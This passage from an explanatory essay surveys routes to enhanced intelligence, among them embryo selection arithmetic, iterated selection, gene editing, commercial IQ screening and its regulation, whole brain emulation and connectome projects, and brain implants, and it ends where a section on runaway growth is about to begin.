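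John K. Clark (1996), in *Algernon's Law ?*, objected on the same mailing list that nature has not produced every good idea, since it never produced the wheel. This objection weakens the law as a claim about surgery or machines, because an operation that is simple for a surgeon may correspond to no mutation. It applies less to the law as a claim about single genes, which evolution can try out one at a time. Another subscriber, Michael Bowling, limited the law differently in an exchange that Yudkowsky quoted in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997). Bowling wrote that, under the law, an enhancement would put the fitness of a person's genes at risk, but that the law sets no limit on how large the enhancement could be.

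Yudkowsky did not regard the law as absolute. He wrote that what is good for our genes is not always good for us, and that people could design packages of changes, each harmful alone, that evolution would need eons to assemble. His own proposals involved brain surgery rather than genetics. He suggested stimulating an emotional centre in a child's brain, after trials on chimpanzees, so that the abilities connected with it would take over neurons from other abilities. This would produce a specialist with blind spots. He used himself as his main human example, and part of his evidence was a school test whose statistics he later called worthless.

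Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned the idea into a more careful test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why humans have not already evolved that way. One acceptable answer is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a serious drawback when food was scarce but matters little to people with enough to eat. A larger head made birth more dangerous before surgeons could perform caesarean sections safely. Another answer is that the traits people value differ from those that evolution favours. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more surviving descendants, so a gene that made people wiser and happier but gave them fewer children would tend to disappear. Finally, evolution may be unable to reach a better design because every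 step on the way would be worse than what exists, or because it has not had time.

A changed trade-off therefore suggests where to look for an enhancement, but researchers still have to find it. The evidence on single genes so far fits the law fairly well. In 1998 researchers reported that a variant of the gene IGF2R was more common in very bright children, but their follow-up study failed to confirm it. Far larger studies have since found many common variants associated with intelligence, all with tiny effects. A rare mutation in the gene RIMS1 looked more promising because carriers in one family scored higher on verbal tests than their relatives, but it also destroys their sight. Tsien's mice may have had a drawback too. A team at Washington University reported in 2001 that the mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain, although Tsien's group disputed the interpretation. In people, some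 mutations that make NR2B receptors overactive cause epilepsy and intellectual disability.

The law does not rule out embryo selection. Thousands of common variants affect intelligence, most by a fraction of an IQ point, and natural selection acts on each too weakly to bring all the favourable versions together in one person. Someone who can read the DNA of several embryos can pick the one with the best combination.

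### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a laboratory can remove a few cells from each and read their DNA. To compare the embryos, it calculates a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. Researchers find these variants through a genome-wide association study, in which they test the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people for variants that are more common in those who measure higher on the trait. The laboratory then adds up an embryo's variants, weighting each by the size of its association with the trait.

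Selection can yield no more than the differences between brothers and sisters allow. IQ tests are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15 points (about two-thirds of people fall within 15 points of the average), so the variance, which is the square of that, is 225. Suppose common variants account for half of it. Only about half of that genetic variance appears among the children of the same two parents, because the other half consists of differences between families. The standard deviation of the genetic differences among siblings is then:

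$$\sigma = \sqrt{225 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 7.5 \text{ IQ points}$$

The next quantity is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average. For draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected maximum $E_n$, in standard deviations, is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. Finally, the score is imperfect. If its correlation with the true genetic value among siblings is $a$, an embryo that is one standard deviation above its siblings in score is on average only $a$ standard deviations above them in genetic value. So:

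$$\text{expected gain} = E_n \times \sigma \times a$$

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a spread of 7.5 points and in effect set $a$ to 1, as if researchers had already identified every common variant and its effect. Choosing the best of ten embryos then yields $1.54 \times 7.5 \times 1 \approx 11.5$ points. The calculation is correct but assumes a perfect polygenic score, which nobody had in 2014 or has now. Even with that assumption, they expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

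Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, applied the same kind of calculation to a real score. They built the score from a study of about 235,000 people and tested it on 919 young Greek men, in whom it explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability. A perfect score would explain 50 per cent, so $a$ is $\sqrt{0.043/0.5}$, or 0.29. The best of five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, then gains $1.16 \times 7.5 \times 0.29 \approx 2.5$ points, the figure they published. For ten embryos the formula gives 3.4 points. They also paired the men's genomes at random, as if the men were couples, and simulated ten embryos for each pair. The typical gain was about 3 points.

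The two papers mostly agree about the method but differ about what the score can predict. They also differ on one calculation. Karavani and colleagues wrote that choosing from 1,000 embryos would yield only about 1.7 times as much as choosing from ten. That figure follows from an approximation in which the gain is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos, which makes the ratio $\sqrt{3}$. The exact expected maxima are 3.24 and 1.54, a ratio of 2.1. The discrepancy hardly affects their conclusion, because even 1,000 embryos would yield only about 7 points with their score.

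A better score would help more than a larger number of embryos, and one way to improve the score is to test more people. For education, a trait closely related to IQ, scores explained 3.2 per cent of the variance when studies included about 300,000 people and 11 per cent when they included 1.1 million. Karavani and colleagues expected a study of ten million people to raise the IQ gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 7 points. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen used an estimate that common variants explain at least a third of the variance to put the upper limit for the best of ten at 9 points.

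These estimates may be too high, because a score that predicts well across a population can do worse within a family. Parents who carry variants associated with education also tend to provide homes full of books, so the score partly measures the home. Embryos of the same couple would all grow up in that home, so this part of the score doesn't help to choose between them. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev used an estimate from sibling comparisons that common variants explain only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. He simulated 100,000 families and found that choosing among ten embryos with the best possible score of this kind would yield about 6 IQ points. The best available score explained 4.9 per cent of the variance.

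The formula reproduces all of these results, so the choice of the first column below settles most of the argument about yields.

| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (the score that Karavani and colleagues tested) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 14% (upper limit from sibling comparisons) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 33% (upper limit from population estimates) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
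| 50% (assumed by Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

These figures are averages, and the result for any one child can be quite different. Karavani and colleagues considered a fairly optimistic case in which the score explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ and the couple chooses from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ rises from 100 to 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below average. They then tested the method on height, which scores predict much better, using data from 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and was shorter than the family's average in 5.

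Clinics also have fewer embryos to choose from than the arithmetic suggests. At 35, about a third of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, and at 40 about 60 per cent do. An embryo with an excellent score may fail to implant. Parents may also care about other traits. If a couple gives equal weight to four traits whose scores are unrelated, the gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. The variants that raise IQ scores are also associated with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia.

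Even a small rise in the average score can make very high scores much more common. If the spread stayed the same, a gain of 11.5 points would make scores above 145 nearly ten times as common among the selected children, and a gain of 3 points would make them nearly twice as common. If people with very high scores make a disproportionate share of discoveries, that might speed up science noticeably. But IVF accounts for less than 3 per cent of births in the United States. Average scores there also rose by about 3 points a decade during much of the twentieth century without genetic selection, which is roughly the gain a family would get by using the 2019 score to choose the best of ten embryos.

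### Many generations in a dish

Cattle breeders have made much faster progress with genetic scores, and Karavani and colleagues attribute this mostly to shorter generations. Breeders can now score a bull's DNA at birth, instead of waiting until his daughters give milk to judge him. Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to go further by removing childhood from the cycle. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described the proposal in its current form in 2009.

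A laboratory would score a batch of embryos and choose the best. It would extract stem cells from them, turn the cells into eggs and sperm, and combine those from different embryos to make a new batch. Each cycle might take months instead of decades. After enough cycles, the laboratory would implant an embryo in a woman. Assuming perfectly accurate scores and allowing for diminishing returns, Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of every ten embryos would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five cycles and up to 130 after ten.

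This version of the biological route comes closest to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, part of an online reading group, summarizes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as claiming that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. A gain of 130 points is hard to interpret, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people and there is nobody to rank such a person against. The prediction also assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up in the same way far outside the range researchers have measured. This is not absurd, since breeders have pushed some traits in animals a long way, but they have also produced chickens and dairy cattle with serious health problems.

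The main obstacle is that nobody can yet make normal human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in culture and produced healthy pups from them. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method for humans. They placed the nuclei of skin cells in donor eggs and induced the eggs to discard half the chromosomes. The team made and fertilised 82 eggs. About 9 per cent developed to the stage at which clinics would implant an embryo, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

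Iterated selection would also need this to work many times in a row, even though cells pick up mutations and lose some of the chemical marks that control their genes each time a laboratory grows them. The score would become less accurate too, because many of its variants have no effect themselves but lie near one that does, and each new mixing of chromosomes separates some of these pairs. A laboratory could run ten cycles in a few years but would still have to wait about two decades to learn whether the first person was healthy and highly intelligent.

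### Editing many genes at once

Selection is limited to the combinations that the parents happen to produce, whereas an editor could in principle write any combination into a single embryo. Branwen described this advantage in *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016). He had in mind CRISPR, in which a strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen DNA sequence and the enzyme cuts it. Newer versions change a single letter of DNA without cutting both of its strands.

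One of the stronger common variants changes a test score by about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 IQ points, so a hundred correct edits might add 30 points. *SRG 4* also describes "spell-checking", in which gene editing would replace the rare, slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries with the normal versions. According to a study that Karavani and colleagues cite, rare variants may account for more than half of the genetic differences in intelligence. Selection with current scores mostly misses these variants.

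Gene editing would first require knowing which variants to change. An association study usually identifies a stretch of DNA containing dozens of variants that people tend to inherit together, and changing the wrong one does nothing. Embryo selection avoids this problem, since an embryo with the marker usually has the effective variant as well. Rare mutations with an effect are even harder to identify, because each has too few carriers for anyone to measure a small effect.

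Editing can also damage embryos. In 2020 a team at Columbia University used CRISPR on human embryos to repair a mutation that causes blindness, and found that about half of the embryos they cut had lost a large piece of the chromosome or all of it. Newer editors that do not cut both strands of the DNA should reduce this risk, but they sometimes change neighbouring letters, and small error rates add up across a hundred targets. An edit may also take in some of an embryo's cells and not in others, so testing a few cells can't prove that the rest are correct.

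Researchers have made dozens of edits in animals. The company eGenesis reported pig kidneys with 69 edits in 2023, but most of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence. More importantly, the company edited cells in a dish, picked out those that had changed correctly, and cloned pigs from them. Using this method to produce a child would mean cloning a human embryo. Many countries forbid that, and cloning animals still fails far more often than it succeeds.

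Peter Visscher and colleagues revived the debate in *Nature* in January 2025 with *Heritable polygenic editing*. They calculated that changing about ten well-chosen variants per disease could greatly reduce a person's lifetime risk of several common diseases, including Alzheimer's and type 2 diabetes. They did not claim that anyone could do this safely yet, and the journal published a reply in which other scientists called such editing unsafe and unproven. Intelligence would be a harder target than the diseases they modeled because no single variant accounts for much of its inherited variation, as one does for the inherited risk of Alzheimer's.

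### What companies sell and what the law allows

Companies began selling polygenic screening of embryos while researchers were still arguing about whether it worked. In 2019, just as the paper by Karavani and colleagues appeared, a company co-founded by the physicist Stephen Hsu announced that it had screened embryos for polygenic traits, according to *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* in Biopolitical Times, which is published by a group that campaigns against human genetic modification. The first baby publicly known to have come from such screening was born in 2020, from an embryo her parents chose based on its risk of disease.

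Companies began offering to predict embryos' intelligence soon afterwards. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to rank wealthy couples' embryos by predicted IQ, charging up to $50,000 for 100 embryos. The company promised a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics announced a service for about $6,000 that covered IQ along with many diseases and other traits. A third company, Herasight, launched publicly the following month with prices up to $50,000. A commenter at the online magazine *Aporia* reported that Herasight's online calculator showed a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos.

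A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the formula above offers a way to check the figure. A gain of 7 points from ten embryos would require a score that explains about 18 per cent of the variance among siblings, roughly four times as much as the 2019 score and more than Gusev's upper limit. The company says that it has tested its scores on siblings. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because many volunteers in the underlying studies took a 13-question quiz with a two-minute limit, which measures intelligence poorly and so makes genes look less important than they are. A company can correct for this, but a customer cannot easily judge whether it has corrected by the right amount. Nobody can check the result directly until the children are old enough to take reliable tests.

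In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who works for Herasight and favours the technology, explained that most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. They also weigh disease risks and other traits, so the average gain in intelligence is smaller than the advertised one.

Several embryo-editing ventures appeared in 2025. Preventive, in San Francisco, announced in October that it had raised $30 million to study whether editing could be made safe. Its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, said it wanted to correct mutations that cause disease. Neither company had announced a pregnancy or offered to edit for intelligence. The only scientist known to have made edited babies, He Jiankui, altered a single gene in an attempt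 to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

The law treats embryo selection and editing differently. In the United States, no federal law restricts the traits for which parents may select, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain prohibits such pregnancies. It also allows clinics to test embryos only for conditions that its fertility regulator has approved, and IQ is not one of them. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients had got around this restriction by asking their clinics for the embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight. Karavani and colleagues surveyed the rules in 2019 and found that China and Israel did not permit selection for traits, and that much of Europe allowed testing only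 where the risk of a serious disease was high.

Medical geneticists have mostly opposed polygenic screening, even for disease. The European Society of Human Genetics called it unproven and unethical in a 2022 statement. In 2024, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised clinics not to offer it as a service. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes it as still experimental, with most of the data coming from models rather than births. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, a paper on regulation, objects that a score can't diagnose anything and predicts worst for people unlike those in the original study. Most participants in that study had European ancestry, so other families would pay the same price for a weaker prediction. In May 2025, three international and American cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on using gene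 editing to make babies.

### Parents, equality and the old eugenics

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one likely to have the best life, which includes selecting for intelligence. On this view, embryo selection harms no one, since the rejected embryos would usually never have become children anyway. Bostrom and Roache (2008) add in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* that greater intelligence can also benefit other people. Being tall is an advantage mainly because others are shorter, so nobody would gain much if everyone grew taller, but a more intelligent person may cure a disease or write a program that others find useful.

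Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, accepts in *A not so new eugenics* that the case for enhancement follows straightforwardly if we judge actions only by their consequences, and he sees this as a reason for alarm. If parents must have the best child they can, in a prejudiced society they may have to select for whatever sex or skin colour will give the child the easiest life. The result starts to look like the eugenics of a century ago, even without a government to enforce it. Other critics fear a genetically enhanced upper class closer to Silver's GenRich. If embryo selection costs $50,000, its first customers will be people whose children already have most advantages. A gain of 3 IQ points will not split humanity into two species, though, and a good school or clean water may do more for a poor child than choosing the best of ten embryos does for a rich one.

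Public opinion of embryo screening depends heavily on its purpose. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a survey of American adults published in 2024, about three-quarters approved of screening for physical diseases, but only about a third approved of screening for behavioural traits. The encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection* cites earlier surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of selecting for intelligence. It compares this reluctance with attitudes to IVF before the first IVF birth in 1978.

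## Nanotechnology inside the brain and the copying of minds

Enhancing embryos means waiting for the children to grow up. Advocates of nanotechnology hoped to avoid this wait by working on adult brains, with machines small enough to reach single neurons and read them, connect them to computers or replace them. If such machines could read every neuron, engineers could copy a whole mind onto other hardware. The copy would be no more intelligent than the original at first, but it could run faster (a million times faster, on Drexler's estimate), and its owners could make more copies and experiment on them.

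### Copying without understanding

Drexler proposed this in 1986 to get around a weakness in his case for AI. He thought programming a genuinely intelligent machine would require new discoveries in psychology, and he didn't want to rely on them. Copying a brain seemed to require none. Neurobiologists would use virus-sized molecular machines to examine the brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Once neurobiologists knew how neurons worked, engineers would build artificial ones and connect them in the same pattern. Drexler reasoned that the copy would think if its parts and the connections between them were right.

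He compared this to a compiler, which translates a program from one computer language into another, and to a photocopier. Both work without any understanding of the content. But the designers of the photocopier knew that only the pattern of light and dark on the page mattered, so they could ignore the chemistry of the ink. Nobody knows which physical properties of the brain a copier could ignore, and a critique of brain emulation in the American journal The New Atlantis lists this among the questions that the project has to answer. Copying a mind therefore requires a fairly complete theory of neurons, though perhaps not a theory of thought.

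In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil wanted less from the scan. He compared it to the Human Genome Project and hoped it would provide templates for intelligent machines, since the brain is a proven design that took evolution billions of years to produce. Such templates could be useful even if they left out much of the brain's detail.

### Dead brains and living ones

A dead brain is much easier to map than a living one. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, worked out how to map a dead brain with electron microscopes, without using assemblers. Many microscopes would photograph thin slices of the brain in parallel, and software would trace each cell from slice to slice. Merkle predicted that a complete analysis of the connections in a human brain was only a few decades away.

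Merkle also estimated the brain's computing power from its energy supply. A nerve impulse in an insulated fibre jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart, and he calculated that each jump costs about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ joules. If the brain spends about 10 watts on signalling, the number of jumps per second is at most:

$$\frac{10}{5 \times 10^{-15}} = 2 \times 10^{15}$$

This is close to the estimates that others made by counting synapses or scaling up the retina.

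In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who is awake. The surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and a computer builds a simulation of that layer. The patient can press a button to switch between the simulation and the real tissue. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection to the simulation permanent, removes the redundant cells and starts on the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on the computer.

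This procedure is attractive because the patient does not die at any obvious moment. Philosophers disagree about whether it would work. John Searle argued that conscious experience might fade while the patient's behaviour stayed the same. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this was implausible, because such a patient would reason clearly yet be completely wrong about what they were experiencing. The case for runaway intelligence does not depend on who is right, because a copy could design machines well whether or not it felt anything.

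The engineering is a more immediate problem. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) pointed out that Moravec's surgeon has to scan living, changing tissue while connecting to it at a scale of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. They did not expect gradual replacement to come first, because anyone with that technology could take a brain apart and scan the pieces, which is easier.

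Scanning from outside the head is no easier. Sandberg and Bostrom cited measurements in cats showing that each heartbeat moves the brain by 110 to 266 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and breathing moves it by up to 950. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 0.05 micrometres across. Magnetic resonance imaging can't resolve anything smaller than about 8 micrometres in living tissue, because the water molecules it detects move too much.

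In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) proposed that billions of "nanobots", robots about the size of a blood cell, could scan the brain from inside by travelling through its capillaries, which pass close to every neuron. He expected this to happen during the 2020s. By about 2030, he expected nanobots also to send signals to neurons, replacing what a person saw and felt with a virtual world, and to connect the brain to artificial intelligence. He considered the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a human mind. In a sequel published in 2024, he still expected nanobots to link brains to computers in the 2030s.

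Robert Freitas, who has written at length about medical nanorobots, sketched a network of fibres inside the body to carry such a system's data, with a capacity of $10^{18}$ bits per second. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the network would take up 30 cubic centimetres, equal to about 41 per cent of the volume of blood in the brain, and might obstruct blood flow if it ran inside the vessels. They thought nobody knew enough about how such machines would interact with living cells to say whether the idea was feasible.

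### Emergency neurotranscendence

Yudkowsky's plan of 1999–2000 included putting machines in the brain as a last resort, in case nanotechnology came first and his brute-force seed AI failed. He called this "emergency neurotranscendence". His allies would attach nanodevices to individual neurons to change or expand how the neurons processed information, trying every method they could think of to give a brain more raw power. The enhanced person would then write the seed AI, or at least find a way to save humanity from the consequences of nanotechnology.

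He recognized the main objection, which is that most of these methods need devices that can operate inside a human body. He considered that a far more advanced application than weapons that operate in the open air. This seems right, since a medical device, unlike a weapon, has to avoid poisoning the patient, blocking a blood vessel or provoking the immune system. The weapons would therefore probably come first, and the medical devices might come too late. His group would have to design the devices in advance, trust whoever controlled the technology to help, or "cut a lot of corners on safety".

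He also proposed a harmless form of enhancement that needed no nanotechnology. People would watch their own brain activity on a scanner and try to learn what it looked like when they were rationalising, so that they could stop.

### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap on improved versions of existing microscopes, and thought molecular nanotechnology might speed up the work. They distinguished a simulation, which reproduces some properties of a system, from an emulation, which reproduces all the relevant ones.

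The first is scanning, in which a laboratory preserves the brain with chemicals or by freezing it, cuts it into slices and photographs every part. The workshop participants agreed that each pixel should measure 5 by 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and each slice should be 50 nanometres thick. Images of a whole human brain at roughly this resolution would fill about $10^{21}$ bytes, or a billion terabytes.

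The next step is translation, in which software aligns the images, corrects distortions, fills in missing data and follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice. It also has to find the synapses, identify the type of each cell, and work out from what is visible how each part behaves. The software then combines the resulting database of parts and connections with equations for how neurons work.

Finally, a computer runs the model together with a simulated body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement begin to think and perceive less well within days. Simulating the body and surroundings takes little computing power compared with running the model, since a convincing virtual world needs only a few hundred trillion operations per second.

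All this depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. A programmer can ignore the individual electrons in a computer, because a small disturbance to one of them doesn't change a 0 into a 1. If the brain has a similar cut-off in scale, a model can ignore everything below it. They wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such cut-off exists. The computing power required depends almost entirely on where the cut-off lies.

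| Smallest thing in the model | Operations per second | Earliest year at a cost of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons that fire | $10^{18}$ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of small parts of each neuron | $10^{22}$ | 2033–2068 |
| The same, with the chemistry in each part | $10^{25}$ | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2111–2201 |

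The earlier date in each row assumes that all computers improve as fast as supercomputers had, and the later one uses the slower trend for ordinary machines. Most of the workshop's participants thought the answer lay in the middle three rows, which still differ by a factor of ten million. The row for firing neurons also contains a small error, since its inputs ($10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations each, a thousand times a second) multiply to $10^{19}$. The supercomputer El Capitan exceeds the published figure but cost about $600 million, so 2019 was too early.

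The roadmap also explains how emulation could arrive suddenly. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will emulate a mouse years before a human, which will give everyone some warning. But if the last obstacle is understanding neurons or interpreting the images, computers will already be powerful enough when someone solves it, and the step from a simple animal to a person could be short. Computers have moved ahead of the other two requirements. The scale of the scanning may still prevent a surprise, because a project that needs huge numbers of microscopes would be hard to miss.

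### A fly's brain and a speck of mouse cortex

When Sandberg and Bostrom were writing, the only adult animal with a complete wiring diagram was the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton University, published the diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The brain occupies less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. An earlier team had cut it into about 7,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick, and photographed them, producing about 100 terabytes of images. Software traced the cells, but correcting its many mistakes took an estimated 33 person-years of work.

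In April 2025 MICrONS, a group of more than 150 researchers, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of its brain. This piece of tissue contains more than 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses and about four kilometres of nerve fibre. Before killing the mouse, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while it watched films, so they can compare what a cell did with what it was connected to. They then cut the tissue into about 28,000 slices and photographed them with several automated electron microscopes, which took around six months.

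The images fill 1.6 petabytes ($1.6 \times 10^{15}$ bytes). A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution it would produce

$$1.6 \times 10^{15} \times 1.4 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bytes}$$

which is very close to the figure in the roadmap. The same microscopes would need about 700,000 years. Merkle was right that electron microscopes and software could do the job, but his few decades have passed and the largest finished map of a brain is the size of a grain of sand.

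### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and roughly how large each synapse is. It doesn't directly show how strongly a synapse acts, how that strength changes with experience, or which ion channels (membrane pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour) a cell has. The images for the fly also miss most electrical synapses, where current passes straight from one cell to another.

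Chemical signals that spread beyond synapses are another gap. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, substances that alter how neurons respond and so affect mood, learning and attention. Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release, can drift 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres through the tissue, passing thousands of synapses. The spinal cord has about 13.5 million neurons and can also learn, so some learned skills are stored outside the brain. An emulation of the brain alone might have to relearn how to use a body, which could take months.

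Research on the worm suggests how much these omissions matter. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because some neurons influence others through chemicals released outside synapses. Nearly forty years after the wiring diagram appeared, researchers still could not use it to determine how signals travel through the worm's 302 neurons.

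The fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of its brain in which all neurons follow the same simple rule and differ only in their wiring and predicted neurotransmitters. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active, and about nine in ten of the model's testable predictions agreed with experiments. The same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and trained it to detect motion. Training filled in properties that the wiring diagram lacked, and the simulated cells then responded much as real ones do. Researchers may therefore be able to infer some of the missing information, at least in circuits whose purpose they know.

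In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed under the control of a brain model based on this work, and promoted the fly as an upload. The model's wiring diagram stops at the neck, so the team had to decide how signals from the brain should drive the legs, and relied on existing software to produce the steps. A real fly generates its steps with circuits in its nerve cord, which other groups mapped in 2025. The model also cannot form new memories.

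Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a stricter test, which is to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the copy remembers what it learned. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. No one has yet reported passing their test, even with a worm.

Larger simulations are further from being copies. In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers announced that they had run a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku took about half a minute to compute each second of activity. The researchers built the model from data on many animals, so it does not copy the brain of any individual mouse.

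### Electrodes in living people

Existing brain–computer interfaces read living brains with electrodes. The implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts a few millimetres into the cortex. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first recipient in January 2024 and was soon playing chess by moving a cursor with his thoughts. Several threads slipped out of place within weeks, and the company adjusted its software to compensate. By January 2026, 21 people had received the implant.

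If each electrode takes 20,000 readings a second at 10 bits each, the implant collects about 200 million bits per second. Freitas's network would carry five billion times as much. Most of the implant's data is noise or repetition, and Arbaugh controlled his cursor at only about 8 bits per second. Ordinary speech conveys about 39 bits per second. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to turn a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text. The system got 97 per cent of the words right, at roughly a fifth of the speed of normal conversation.

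These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and so far none has made a healthy person more intelligent. More electrodes may not change that. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. If the limit is in the brain and not the fingers, a faster connection to a computer would not make a person think much faster. Kurzweil's nanobots would have to add to the thinking itself, and nobody has shown how to do that in a person.

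Two kinds of device reach the brain through blood vessels. One, made by the company Synchron, is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes. Doctors push it up through a vein in the neck until it lies beside the part of the brain that controls movement. Patients have used it to send messages and shop online. The other, reported by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2025, is closer to Kurzweil's idea. The team attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices out of the bloodstream and into an inflamed part of the brain, where the team powered them with infrared light from outside the skull to stimulate nearby neurons. The devices cannot read signals from neurons or move by themselves.

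None of this work used molecular machines of the kind Drexler described. Researchers cut the brains with diamond knives and imaged them with electron microscopes, and manufacturers make the implants with chip-industry methods. The closest thing to a molecular machine was in the MICrONS mouse, whose neurons contained an engineered protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. Drexler expected engineers to start with proteins, and this one works inside living neurons, but the mouse's own cells made it from a gene that researchers had added to its DNA.

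## The arithmetic of runaway growth

A copied engineer running on a fast computer could help to design a faster computer, move onto it and repeat the process. Every argument for runaway growth relies on a cycle like this, but such a cycle can speed up, hold steady or slow down. Drexler and Yudkowsky each worked out a similar-looking example of rapid growth, but Yudkowsky's goes to infinity while Drexler's only reaches very large numbers.

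### Thirty-six doublings

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator, an assembler with instructions for building a copy of itself, floating in a bottle of chemicals. It consists of about a billion atoms and puts a million atoms in place each second, so it finishes a copy in 1,000 seconds. That is about 17 minutes, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions. The original and the copy then build one more each, and so on. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which leaves time for 36 doublings:

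$$2^{36} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{10}$$

The bottle now contains more than 68 billion replicators, which together weigh about a milligram. Drexler calculated that they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two days, if the chemicals had not run out long before.

Every replicator follows the same instructions, so the thirty-sixth doubling takes 1,000 seconds, just like the first, and the last replicator is no better at designing replicators than the first. On its own, this process would give people an enormous number of machines but no new ideas, which is close to the glut of unabsorbed riches that Vinge described.

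Drexler later decided that nobody needed to build tiny self-replicating machines. In his 2006 letter he instead described a 10-kilogram desktop factory that would make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. The arithmetic still applies if the product is another factory. At one hour per copy, 27 doublings would turn one factory into more than a million tonnes of factories in just over a day, if someone kept supplying raw materials and power.

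### Eighteen subjective months

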